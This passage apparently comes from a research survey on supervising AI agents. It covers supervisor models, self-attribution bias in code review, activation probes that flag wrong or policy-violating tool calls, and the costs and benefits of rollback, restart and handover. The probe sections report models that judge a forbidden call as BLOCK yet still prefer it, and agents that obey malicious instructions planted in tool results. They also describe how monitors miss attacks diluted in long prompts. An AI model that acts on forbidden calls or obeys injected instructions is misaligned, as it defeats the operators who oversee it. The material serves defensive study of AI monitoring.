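A supervisor can still help. The result applies to an ideal reader who extracts everything from the context, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a real model can improve by doing more computation on the same information. Tran and Kiela also predict that several agents will become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly, for instance because it is long or noisy. An agent's trajectory is often long or noisy after fifty steps.

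Their experiments tested questions that require combining several facts, with the same reasoning-token budget for each system. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent, a chain of agents 37.6 percent and a debate between agents 38.0 percent. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best. At 100 tokens the multi-agent systems did better, but no system had room for useful reasoning. These were short question-answering tasks without tools, so they provide little evidence about an agent that has spent an hour working on the wrong file.

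Some supervisors have raised success rates while lowering total cost, so extra spending can't explain the gain. With a trained supervisor of 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-Next-80B solved 25.2 percent of its tasks instead of 20.0 percent. The average cost of agent and supervisor together fell from $0.08 to $0.03 because the agent needed fewer steps. This result passes the *PACE* rule for money. However, the supervisor had learned from Opus, so the improvement may come from a stronger model's knowledge rather than from supervision itself.

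*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a supervisor that corrects errors, redirects inefficient work and shortens tool results before the agents read them. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the supervisor raised the solve rate by 6.67 percent and cut token costs by 18.92 percent. Much of the overall saving came from shortening tool results. Without this step, the saving in one test fell from 29.68 to 15.96 percent. The supervisor therefore offset its own cost partly by giving the agents less to read, rather than by judging their work.

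In *SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026), a trained model chose between the agent's possible actions. The agent took fewer steps but solved 51 percent of tasks instead of 57.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues gave the unsupervised agent extra computation to match what the supervisor used. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this for the tests in which a model supervised itself. The 6.2-point gains in those tests could therefore come from the supervisor's role, the extra computation, or both.

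### Whether a fresh context helps

A supervisor also works in a separate context, so it reads the agent's plans and justifications as someone else's work. The agent wrote them itself, which may bias its judgement.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only where a piece of work appeared. A model wrote a patch for a software issue and then rated its correctness, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the patch appeared as material from the user. The researchers then ran the project's tests to see whether the patch was correct.

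The model's ratings had an AUROC (the probability that a correct patch receives a higher rating than an incorrect one) of 0.99 when it rated the patch in a new conversation. The score fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Most of the drop came from inflated ratings for wrong patches, which are the ones a check needs to catch. In one test with unsafe code, a model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

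Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias appeared when the conversation implied that the model was the author, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the work. Allowing more reasoning before the rating did not reliably reduce the bias. This is good evidence that a fresh context can improve a model's judgement even without additional computation. It also fits the finding in *Self-Correction Bench* that models miss errors in their own text that they correct in someone else's.

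Better ratings do not necessarily lead to better reviews. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers looked for the errors, and Song scored them by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Claude scored 28.6 percent in a fresh session and 27.1 percent in the session where it had written the work, a difference that chance could easily explain.

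Claude did score significantly higher in the fresh session than when it reviewed the work again in the same session, where it scored only 21.7 percent. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier report on this experiment, concludes that a separate context "rescues a second look" but does not show that it beats looking once. Even the comparison with same-session review is uncertain. Many of the fresh reviews were in English and the repeated ones mostly in Korean, which may have affected the automatic scoring, and Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output.

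Song also tested whether the second reviewer should be a different model. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. The number of reviews doesn't explain the difference, since both pairs used two. But the mixed pair found only 4.1 points more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, a difference that is not statistically significant. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being better at reviewing this material, rather than from combining two models.

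## Monitors that read the model's internal activations

A supervisor model judges an agent by what the agent has written. Whoever runs the agent's model can also examine the numbers the network computes as it works.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations (5,120 of them in Qwen3-32B). An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the activations from one or more layers to estimate, for example, whether the next tool call will be wrong.

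To build one for the airline agent, a developer would run the agent on many past requests, save the activations just before each tool call, and label each call as right or wrong. Training then finds a weight for each number. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. During a live run, software compares $p$ with a threshold before the harness carries out the call.

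A monitor that reads text can only check what the model has already written. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes inside a live model server, points out that a probe can raise a flag before the model produces the problematic tokens. The activations may also show signs of an error that the output does not, for instance when the agent writes a confident request to cancel the wrong booking.

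*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a probe, like a supervisor that reads only the trajectory, can't add evidence beyond what is in the full text. A probe's advantage is that it can be a very small classifier, because the large model has already interpreted the text.

Probes also require access to the model's weights, or a provider willing to run the probe. A company that uses a closed model through a web service normally receives only its output. Each model needs its own probe, because the same position in the list of activations means something different in another model.

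### Predicting the need for a tool and the risk of a call

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested whether probes can predict an agent's decisions about tools. They used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and NVIDIA's published records of multi-step agent runs. They cut each record off just before the next step, ran the text through the model and averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens. One probe predicted whether the step required a tool, and another predicted whether the coming call carried low, medium or high risk.

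The main version of each probe took its input from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that translates the activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can read the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "password creation, security management". The table compares these probes with simpler ones trained on the raw activations, and with always giving the most common answer. The test sets for the two kinds of probe differed slightly.

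| Prediction | Model | Most common answer every time | Probe on features | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | GPT-OSS 20B | 51.5% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| Tool needed | Gemma 3 27B | 50.9% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Risk level | GPT-OSS 20B | 88.8% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Risk level | Gemma 3 27B | 86.7% | 88.5% | 96.3% |

The risk probes on features were barely more accurate than always answering "low". They recognised 49 of 69 high-risk steps for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, while always answering "low" would miss all of these. But Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels by grouping tools by keyword, such as those for sending email or deleting an account. Once the agent has written its call, a few lines of code could look up the tool and assign the same level, so the risk probe is useful mainly to someone who needs the estimate before then.

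The case for the tool-need probe is clearer, because a gate cannot inspect a call that the model never makes. In a replay of 760 runs, GPT-OSS skipped 343 calls that it should have made, and the probe flagged about 258 of them. On the test data, however, the probe predicted that a tool was needed in 23 percent of the steps that needed none. If the replay had a similar mix of steps, that rate implies roughly 200 false warnings.

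Tatsat and Shater prefer the less accurate probes because an auditor can trace a warning to labelled features. But some of the labels are uninformative, such as "motivation / overcoming challenges", the label for one of the leading features in GPT-OSS's risk score.

The monitor's warnings did not change what any agent did. The paper envisages a system that would use the probes to allow, review or block a step, but leaves interventions during generation to future work. When the researchers set ten leading features to zero, the output of the GPT-OSS tool-need probe changed in 4 of 10 cases. This shows which features the monitor depends on, but not whether the agent's own decision depends on them.

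### Catching wrong tool calls

An agent can also make a call with a plausible but wrong value, such as a valid date for the wrong day. A format check will not catch this error. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect wrong calls from the activations at the last token of each finished call. They started with 18 models and excluded those that got at least 20 percent of their calls wrong.

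For most of the remaining models, the probes distinguished wrong calls from right ones with an AUROC above 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. They worked better on models with 70 billion parameters than on those with about 8 billion, and best in the middle to late layers. For many models, AUROC stayed above 0.75 on types of error that were not in the training data, so the probes seem to detect something more general than particular mistakes.

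An AUROC of this size still allows many false alarms. To catch 90 percent of the errors, a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model also had to flag about 34 percent of the correct calls. These models got roughly one call in ten wrong, so in 1,000 calls the probe would catch 90 of the 100 errors and flag about 306 of the 900 correct calls. More than three quarters of its warnings would be false. For the smaller models, the share of correct calls flagged was 50 to 60 percent.

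Running the model again can be more accurate than using a probe. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with generating each call three times and checking whether the results agreed. On GPT-OSS 20B, the probe caught 53 percent of wrong calls and the agreement check caught 79 percent, with almost no false alarms. The paper's comparison table lists 86 percent for the probe, but that figure averages in its performance on correct calls. On Qwen 7B, the probe caught more wrong calls than the agreement check, 62 percent against 45. The probe also needs no extra runs of the model.

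An even simpler signal is the model's uncertainty about the tokens in its own tool call, which software can calculate from their output probabilities. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tested three models under normal conditions and three kinds of attack. Token uncertainty had a higher AUROC than the hidden-state probe in all twelve combinations of model and condition, but the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-14B under an attack that tried to override its instructions. In that case, the probe scored 0.43, worse than chance, and token uncertainty scored 0.76.

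Yeats and colleagues found instead that probes outperformed a similar uncertainty measure. Timing may explain the disagreement. Bhandari and Lingthep read the activations before the model wrote the call, while their uncertainty measure covered the call itself. Yeats and colleagues read the activations after the call was complete. An early warning may therefore be less accurate, and a monitor that only has to act before the tool runs can wait for the whole call.

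### Judging an action unsafe and still preferring it

A model might fail to act on what it knows because it has lost the relevant information by the time it chooses an action, or because it still has the information but doesn't use it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tried to distinguish these explanations inside three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2.

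In each scenario, an agent could carry out a tool call that a stated policy forbade. In one version of the scenario, the model judged the call by answering ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other it chose between that call and alternatives. Across 60 test scenarios, Qwen correctly answered BLOCK but still preferred the forbidden call in 16, while Mistral did so in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

To test whether the information was still present in the action version, the researchers trained a probe on activations from the judgment version and applied it unchanged to the action version. The probe separated forbidden from permitted calls in kinds of scenario it had not seen, with a best AUROC of 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These scores come from the best layers, picked after the fact, so they are somewhat inflated. They still count against the idea that the information disappears.

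In a separate, easier test on Qwen, the transferred probe ranked the cases perfectly, but with its original threshold it classified them no better than chance. A new threshold raised accuracy to 97 percent. A developer who moved a probe to a different kind of prompt without recalibrating it could end up with a useless monitor.

The next experiment tested what the signals control. Chen and colleagues measured the model's leaning in each version with a margin:

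$$m_J = \log p(\text{ALLOW}) - \log p(\text{BLOCK}), \qquad m_A = \ell(a_t) - \log \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{alt}}} e^{\ell(a)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the forbidden call, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{alt}}$ is the set of alternatives, and $\ell$ is the log probability the model assigns to a call, adjusted for length. They calculated the small change to the activations that would lower $m_J$ fastest (the judgment push) and the one that would lower $m_A$ fastest (the action push). They added each push to the activations just before the model answered. Positive numbers in the table mean a shift towards safety.

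| Model | Judgment push, effect on judgment | Judgment push, effect on action | Action push, effect on action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.00199 | 0.095 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.66 | −0.00165 | 0.046 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6.52 | 0.00066 | 0.064 |

The judgment push moved the action margin only 1 to 4 percent as far as the action push did, and in Gemma it moved the margin in the wrong direction. Some of this difference is expected, because the action push was designed to change that margin. Comparing the judgment push with a random push of the same size is more informative. When a written BLOCK judgment came before the model's choice of action in the same text, the judgment push did not clearly affect that choice more than the random push did.

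Written words had much more influence. Putting BLOCK instead of ALLOW in the prompt before the choice moved the action margin by 0.10 to 0.15, more than the action push did in the main test. This fits Aggarwal's result that models made better decisions when prompted to classify the question first. It also suggests that software could use a probe to turn the internal signal into a written warning or a refusal that the model would not have produced from the signal alone. Chen and colleagues did not test such a system. They scored preferences among prepared options and did not let the agents carry out whole tasks.

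### Cost compared with a supervising model

A probe needs little extra computation because the agent's model computes the activations anyway. In a timing test by Gao, recording one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a single request.

Google uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared them with language models that read the same requests. The chosen probe had a weighted error rate of 2.6 percent, against 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7 for the smaller Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Consulting Flash only when the probe's result was inconclusive gave a lower error rate than Flash alone for about a fiftieth of its cost, although the margins of error were wide.

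Long inputs were the hardest case. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of the attacks placed in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The chosen probe averaged its score over each short stretch of text, used the highest average, and missed 3 percent. An agent's trajectory can also grow very long, so a probe tested only on short examples may fail late in a run.

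Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe that scored every token processed by Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, during agent runs. The probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7 percent. Both had thresholds meant to flag at most 5 percent of harmless runs. The comparison somewhat favours the probe because the same process labelled its training data and the test data. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the server's output by 0.6 percent, but it ran on an extra graphics processor.

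Live servers also group requests and round numbers differently from the machines researchers use to train probes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that these differences do not harm probes that read the prompt.

These savings apply only to detection. A probe returns a score, while a supervisor can also explain the problem and suggest another approach. So a probe could replace the part of a system like LivePlan that decides when to call the adviser, but not the adviser itself. The systems at Google and Reflection AI (the developer of Beam) also look for users with harmful aims, which is a different task from detecting an honest agent's mistakes.

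### From a score to a useful alarm

A probe can rank cases well overall and still miss unsafe ones when few false alarms are allowed. Gao tried to predict whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent would carry out a malicious instruction it had just read in a tool result. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 5 percent of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. This is possible because AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe attempts, whereas an alarm with a strict threshold depends only on the few highest scores.

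False alarms also accumulate over a run. If each safe step has a probability $p$ of setting off the alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, this is 40 percent after 10 steps and 64 percent after 20. A developer therefore has to set the threshold for whole runs, using runs similar to those the agent will carry out. Gao's thresholds were set for a 10 percent false-alarm rate, but with the main probe-based monitors they produced 19 to 20 percent on new cases.

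Activations improved detection in two of Gao's four settings. Adding them to a simple text classifier raised the detection rate for high-stakes user messages from 38 to 64 percent at the 5 percent setting. They did not improve a stronger text-based monitor of the agent facing malicious instructions.

Alfano and colleagues came closest to showing a better outcome. They replayed recorded attacks on Beam and estimated that the attacks' success rate would fall from 8.27 to 0.56 percent if the system blocked every attack the probe flagged by the end of the response. For ordinary agent errors, the evidence covers only detection. Healy and colleagues describe blocking a suspect call, asking the user or prompting the model again, but do not report how these steps affect task completion, and Gao did not measure the benefit of intervening either. None of these studies shows that an agent with a probe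 completes more of its work correctly, and accurate warnings alone do not guarantee that it would.

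## When an intervention helps and when it harms

An alarm affects a run only when the harness acts on it, for example by undoing the agent's last step, sending a warning, restarting the run or handing the task to a stronger model. Any of these actions can rescue a run that was going to fail, but if the alarm is false, they can also ruin a run that was going to succeed.

### Counting recoveries and disruptions

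Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *The Intervention Paradox* by running agents on the same tasks with and without an intervention. Each task then falls into one of four groups.

| | Fails with the intervention | Succeeds with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | No change | Recovery |
| Succeeds without it | Disruption | No change |

Suppose the agent fails a share $p$ of the tasks by itself. The intervention recovers a share $r$ of these failures and disrupts a share $d$ of the successes. The success rate then changes by

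$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Zhang used the same accounting for revised answers, although $p$ there stood for the share of answers that were right at first. The change is positive only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

An intervention that disrupts as often as it recovers therefore helps only an agent that fails more than half the time.

Vasudev and colleagues tried this on a pilot set of 50 household tasks from ALFWorld. Their agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed about 89 percent of the time. The intervention recovered about 12 percent of the failures and disrupted about 56 percent of the successes, so the threshold was

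$$\frac{0.56}{0.12+0.56} \approx 0.82$$

The failure rate was above it, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points:

$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.045$$

The intervention ruined more than half of the successes and still came out ahead, because there were so few of them. With the same $r$ and $d$, an agent that failed only 43 percent of the time would lose about 27 points:

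$$0.43 \times 0.12 - 0.57 \times 0.56 \approx -0.27$$

This second case is only an illustration, because $r$ and $d$ change with the task. Qwen did fail 43 percent of the time on HotPotQA, but its losses there were much smaller than in this example. In one round of 100 questions, it answered 58 correctly by itself. The intervention disrupted 11 of these and recovered 7 of the 42 it had missed, a net loss of 4 points.

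### An accurate critic that lowered success

In these tests, a small critic model predicted at each step whether the run would fail. It was good at telling steps in failed runs from steps in successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted risk exceeded 60 percent, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (rollback), or let the action stand and added a warning. The warning contained only a statement that the action might lead to failure and a request to reconsider. Each run was limited to 15 actions and three interventions.

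Vasudev and colleagues tested both responses with the critic's original probabilities and with probabilities recalibrated to match observed failure rates more closely. The table shows success rates for these four versions. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that often require web searches and other tools.

| Tasks | Agent | Success alone | Success with the critic | Change with the best version |
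|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | −2.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 0.0 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA (30) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | −4.4 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | −3.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld (202) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% | +2.8 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% | +1.1 |
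| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% | +0.5 |

The critic never helped on HotPotQA or GAIA, and it severely hurt MiniMax's performance. The best result, a gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld, is less certain than these losses. Its $p$-value is 0.014, but it is the best of four versions, and the simplest correction for choosing the best multiplies the $p$-value by four, to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the result as evidence that the critic helps there, not as a precise estimate of how much.

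They found that every disruption they analysed happened on a task the agent would have solved within its first two steps. For example, Qwen immediately identified which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. The critic intervened, the agent started searching, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without giving the answer. With MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent.

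The critic was also much less precise in live runs than its AUROC suggests. In the round of 100 HotPotQA questions, 78 runs had at least three interventions, although Qwen alone failed only 42 of the questions. At least 36 of the 58 questions it could answer alone therefore had three or more interventions. An AUROC calculated over all steps is a poor guide to the critic's accuracy at the first step, when it has almost nothing to read. In a related test, runs with rollback at random steps succeeded 49 percent of the time, and runs where the critic triggered rollback about as often succeeded 51 percent of the time. Qwen alone succeeded 57 percent of the time, and none of the six alarm thresholds tested matched that rate.

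Larger critics did not predict failure better. With the same training settings, a critic with 14 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.936 for the original with 0.6 billion. The best of four large versions reached 0.927. Vasudev and colleagues blame the small, narrow training set, which came from only two benchmarks. They did not let the larger critics intervene in runs.

Even a critic that predicted failure perfectly would have had a limited effect. It would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, so $d$ would be zero and the gain would be $p\,r$. False alarms therefore explain the losses. On HotPotQA, the gain without them would have been only 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax, because the agents seldom recovered after a rollback.

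Running each agent twice and always keeping the better result would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, but this assumes perfect judgement about which run is better. When Vasudev and colleagues used the critic to choose between a successful and a failed run, it chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. For coding agents, a good set of tests might choose better.

The paper's success rates are more reliable than its breakdown of recoveries and disruptions by model. It counts 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged, yet it reports a drop of 26 to 30 points. The experiments used small critics, one agent framework and warnings with no specific advice. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so differences of less than about 12 points there could be due to chance. The results are strong evidence against interrupting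 a capable agent with a vague warning, but they do not show that a better-informed intervention would fail.

### The same alarm with a different response

What an alarm is worth also depends on what happens after it. In Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, the example is an alarm that restarts the agent from scratch. Suppose half of all runs would succeed, and the alarm goes off in 90 percent of the failing runs and 10 percent of the successful ones. If a restarted run succeeds with probability $s$, the success rate changes by

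$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times s - 0.5 \times 0.1 \times (1-s) = 0.5\,s - 0.05$$

The alarm is 90 percent accurate whatever $s$ is, but it lowers the success rate by 5 points if restarts never work and raises it by 35 points if they work 80 percent of the time. It breaks even when restarts work 10 percent of the time.

Jain and Vedam also calculated from recorded runs what would happen if the harness restarted a coding agent that had not solved its task within 16 of its 30 budgeted model calls. On seven tasks from SymPy, a mathematics library, this rule would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 82.9 to 85.1 percent. It would have lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 68.6 to 26.3 percent, because DeepSeek often took more than 16 calls to finish. Luna's gain came from a single failed run and did not recur on twelve new tasks.

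In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) kept the alarm and the agent the same and changed only the restart. Their monitor, another model with 0.6 billion parameters, read the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. After an alarm, a fresh copy of the agent took over without the old conversation. In one version the copy started from scratch, and in the other it could inspect the edits from the interrupted run and apply or discard them.

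Without interruptions, the agent, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 66.6 percent of its tasks. At its most sensitive setting, the monitor interrupted 38.8 percent of runs. Based on its reported precision, about 22.8 percent of all runs were interrupted and would have failed, while 16.0 percent were interrupted but would have succeeded. The table covers these two groups.

| Type of restart | Interrupted failures recovered | Interrupted successes lost | Net change |
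|---|---|---|---|
| From nothing | 20.2% (4.6 points) | 27.5% (4.4 points) | +0.2 |
| With the old edits available | 28.9% (6.6 points) | 8.8% (1.4 points) | +5.2 |

Restarting from scratch had almost no net benefit. Keeping the edits helped mainly by making false alarms less harmful, since an agent that had been on the right track could resume its work. The harness normally let the agent finish its current edit before stopping it. When it stopped the agent immediately, the failure rate among interrupted runs that would otherwise have succeeded rose from 8.8 to 18.8 percent.

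The better restart did not use a stronger model, but it raised token use by 43.8 percent over an uninterrupted run, compared with 18.2 percent for a restart from scratch. Some of its extra gain may therefore come from the extra computation.

When most runs succeed and interruptions are very disruptive, a monitor can do more harm than good even if its false alarms are rare. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robots that stop and reset after an alarm, reports a monitor that caught 88 percent of failures but interrupted 7.25 percent of successful runs. For a net benefit, it could have interrupted no more than about 1 percent of them.

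### Equal risk, different best action

A better failure score can't solve this problem, because the right response depends on more than the risk of failure. Suppose two airline runs each have an 80 percent chance of failing. In one, the agent is confused about the fare rules but has changed nothing, so a stronger model could take over and finish the job. In the other, the agent has already cancelled the wrong ticket and the airline can't restore it, so a handover no longer makes sense.

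Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the quantity that does matter. Let $h$ be the run so far and $Q_a(h)$ the expected value of taking action $a$ from that point, including its costs. The advantage of intervening is the expected improvement from using intervention $i$ at this point over letting the agent carry on:

$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

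A failure score describes only the second term. The harness should intervene when the difference is positive. If it can also quit, it should choose the action with the highest value.

Recalibration doesn't supply the missing term. It can make scores match actual failure rates, so that 70 percent of the runs with a score of 0.7 fail. But two runs with the same score still have the same score afterwards, and the usual methods leave the order of all the others unchanged. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated an agent's stated confidence and cut its average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on it were exactly as good as before.

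### Replaying a run to compare actions

An ordinary run log records only the result of the action taken. To find out what would have happened with other actions, Zhang and colleagues replayed runs in ALFWorld, where the same actions always lead to the same state.

1. They replayed a recorded run up to a chosen point and checked that every step matched the original.
2. From that point, they let the agent continue to the end.
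3. They returned to the same point and handed the task to an expert planner built into the simulation.
4. They scored both results and compared them with quitting, which is always worth 0.

A success was worth 1 and a failure −1, with a charge of 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for a handover. If continuing fails after five steps, for example, it is worth −1.05. If the expert succeeds after ten steps, the handover is worth 0.85. The regret of a decision is the value of the best action minus the value of the chosen one, so continuing has a regret of 1.90 here and quitting has a regret of 0.85. Over $N$ such points, the average regret of a decision rule $\pi$ is

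$$R(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\max_a u_a(h_j) - u_{\pi(h_j)}(h_j)\right]$$

where $u_a(h_j)$ is the measured value of action $a$ at point $h_j$.

The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict a single number from 26 features of the run so far, such as the step count and the type of the latest action. Two cut-offs turned that number into a decision to continue, hand over or quit. The researchers kept the features, model type and method for choosing the cut-offs the same, and changed only what the model learned to predict. The last row of the table is an exception because it uses two predictions and a different rule to combine them.

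| What the model learned to predict | Average regret, main test | Average regret, points spread over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing would fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| The advantage of handing over | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Whether handing over would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| The value of handing over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both values | 0.069 | 0.095 |

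Changing the training label from failure to the value of handing over cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. Neither a stronger monitor nor more information about the run can explain this. In the raw outcomes, among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting was best in 48 percent, but the score did not distinguish between the two.

The expert planner was very capable, so if even the expert would fail, the task is probably hopeless and the harness should quit. When the researchers let the expert take only two or three steps, the single predictions about handing over did worse on average than the failure score. Only the pair of values, one for continuing and one for intervening, still did better. A developer whose fallback is limited would therefore have to estimate both values.

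### A real handover, and where the gains were small

Most real work has no equivalent of the expert planner, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a handover to GPT-5.4 on 300 new ALFWorld tasks. The agents were two older models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Decision rule | Tasks completed | Handed over | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 24.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always hand over | 40.0% | 100% | 0% |
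| Use the failure score | 37.3% | 48.0% | 26.7% |
| Use predictions trained on the outcomes of actions | 45.0% | 35.0% | 28.3% |

The last rule completed more tasks than the failure score while handing over fewer of them. Every rule that handed over tasks gave them to the same stronger model, so that model's strength can't explain the difference. However, the last rule also used all the features of the run directly instead of one score. Unlike the earlier test, this one therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the training label. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handovers rather than better decisions to quit.

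By the researchers' measure of value, the best rule averaged 0.020 per task and the failure score averaged −0.146. Quitting at the first opportunity would have averaged −0.010, so even the best rule was hardly better than giving up when a failure subtracts as much as a success adds.

The benefit was smaller where the intervention was weaker. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the intervention gave the agent the next three correct actions before it took over again, and replacing the failure score reduced regret from 0.245 to 0.169. On GSM8K and HotPotQA, the same model checked its own answer. Regret fell only from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotPotQA, and the HotPotQA difference could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues substituted a hypothetical check that always gave the right answer, the gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127. The weak check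 probably limited the gain there, since timing an intervention well can't make up for one that rarely works.

A small test of prompts that asked the agent to reflect or make a new plan supports the same conclusion. In each of four versions, at most one of eight cases went better with the prompt than with simply continuing.

Collecting these training data takes about twice as long as recording the continuation alone, although in a related test, using a quarter of the extra branches kept 92 percent of the benefit. The larger obstacle is that the method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. This is possible for a coding project in an isolated copy but not for a live conversation with a customer.

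### Why some interventions do little harm

Newer models have done much better in a test where the intervention was a specific action. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents paid refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, a supervisor was shown the run so far and could replace the action with another, but only once per run. It was not told whether the run would fail. After the replacement, the same agent continued alone. As a control, the researchers replayed the agent's original action from the same point and subtracted the success rate of those runs from the success rate with the replacement.

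Across five supervisors, the success rate rose by 31 to 46 points on 62 runs that would otherwise have failed. On 25 runs that would otherwise have succeeded, it changed by less than one point on average. Each supervisor intervened in 1 to 8 of these 25 runs, but the agent usually completed the task anyway. This puts $d$ close to zero, so the threshold $d/(r+d)$ is also close to zero and such an intervention would help at almost any failure rate.

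The choice of runs favours this result. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated consistently and successes that it repeated in at least 80 percent of restarts. This left out most of the borderline runs, which an interruption is most likely to disrupt.

Still, the gain did not require a stronger model. As a supervisor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised success on the failing runs by 43.5 points, though it had also been the agent in about two thirds of those runs. Its checking added a lot of computation, averaging about 79,000 tokens per run.

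Specific advice can also be wrong. In a companion test, models chose their correction after seeing the whole failed run. On one task, most of them rewrote a faulty email to the customer, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts. One model instead changed a refund amount one step earlier. The agent then failed all five attempts, although it had succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original action.

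Explaining a failure afterwards was also easier for some models than preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points when it knew the run had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised live. In live runs it often intervened early by making the agent read a document, then left the later decision to the agent.

The successful systems in earlier sections limit disruption in similar ways. The airline gate for ineligible cancellations blocked only calls that the records showed to be forbidden, so it stopped almost no runs that would have succeeded. LivePlan, which also lost few successes, blocked only when the signs of trouble were clearest and otherwise just added advice. Intervening early is not harmful in itself. Liu and colleagues report that in all 244 cases where LivePlan turned a failure into a success, its first intervention came in the first third of the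 run. That third can span many steps, because a coding run lasts dozens, whereas many HotPotQA questions need only one or two.

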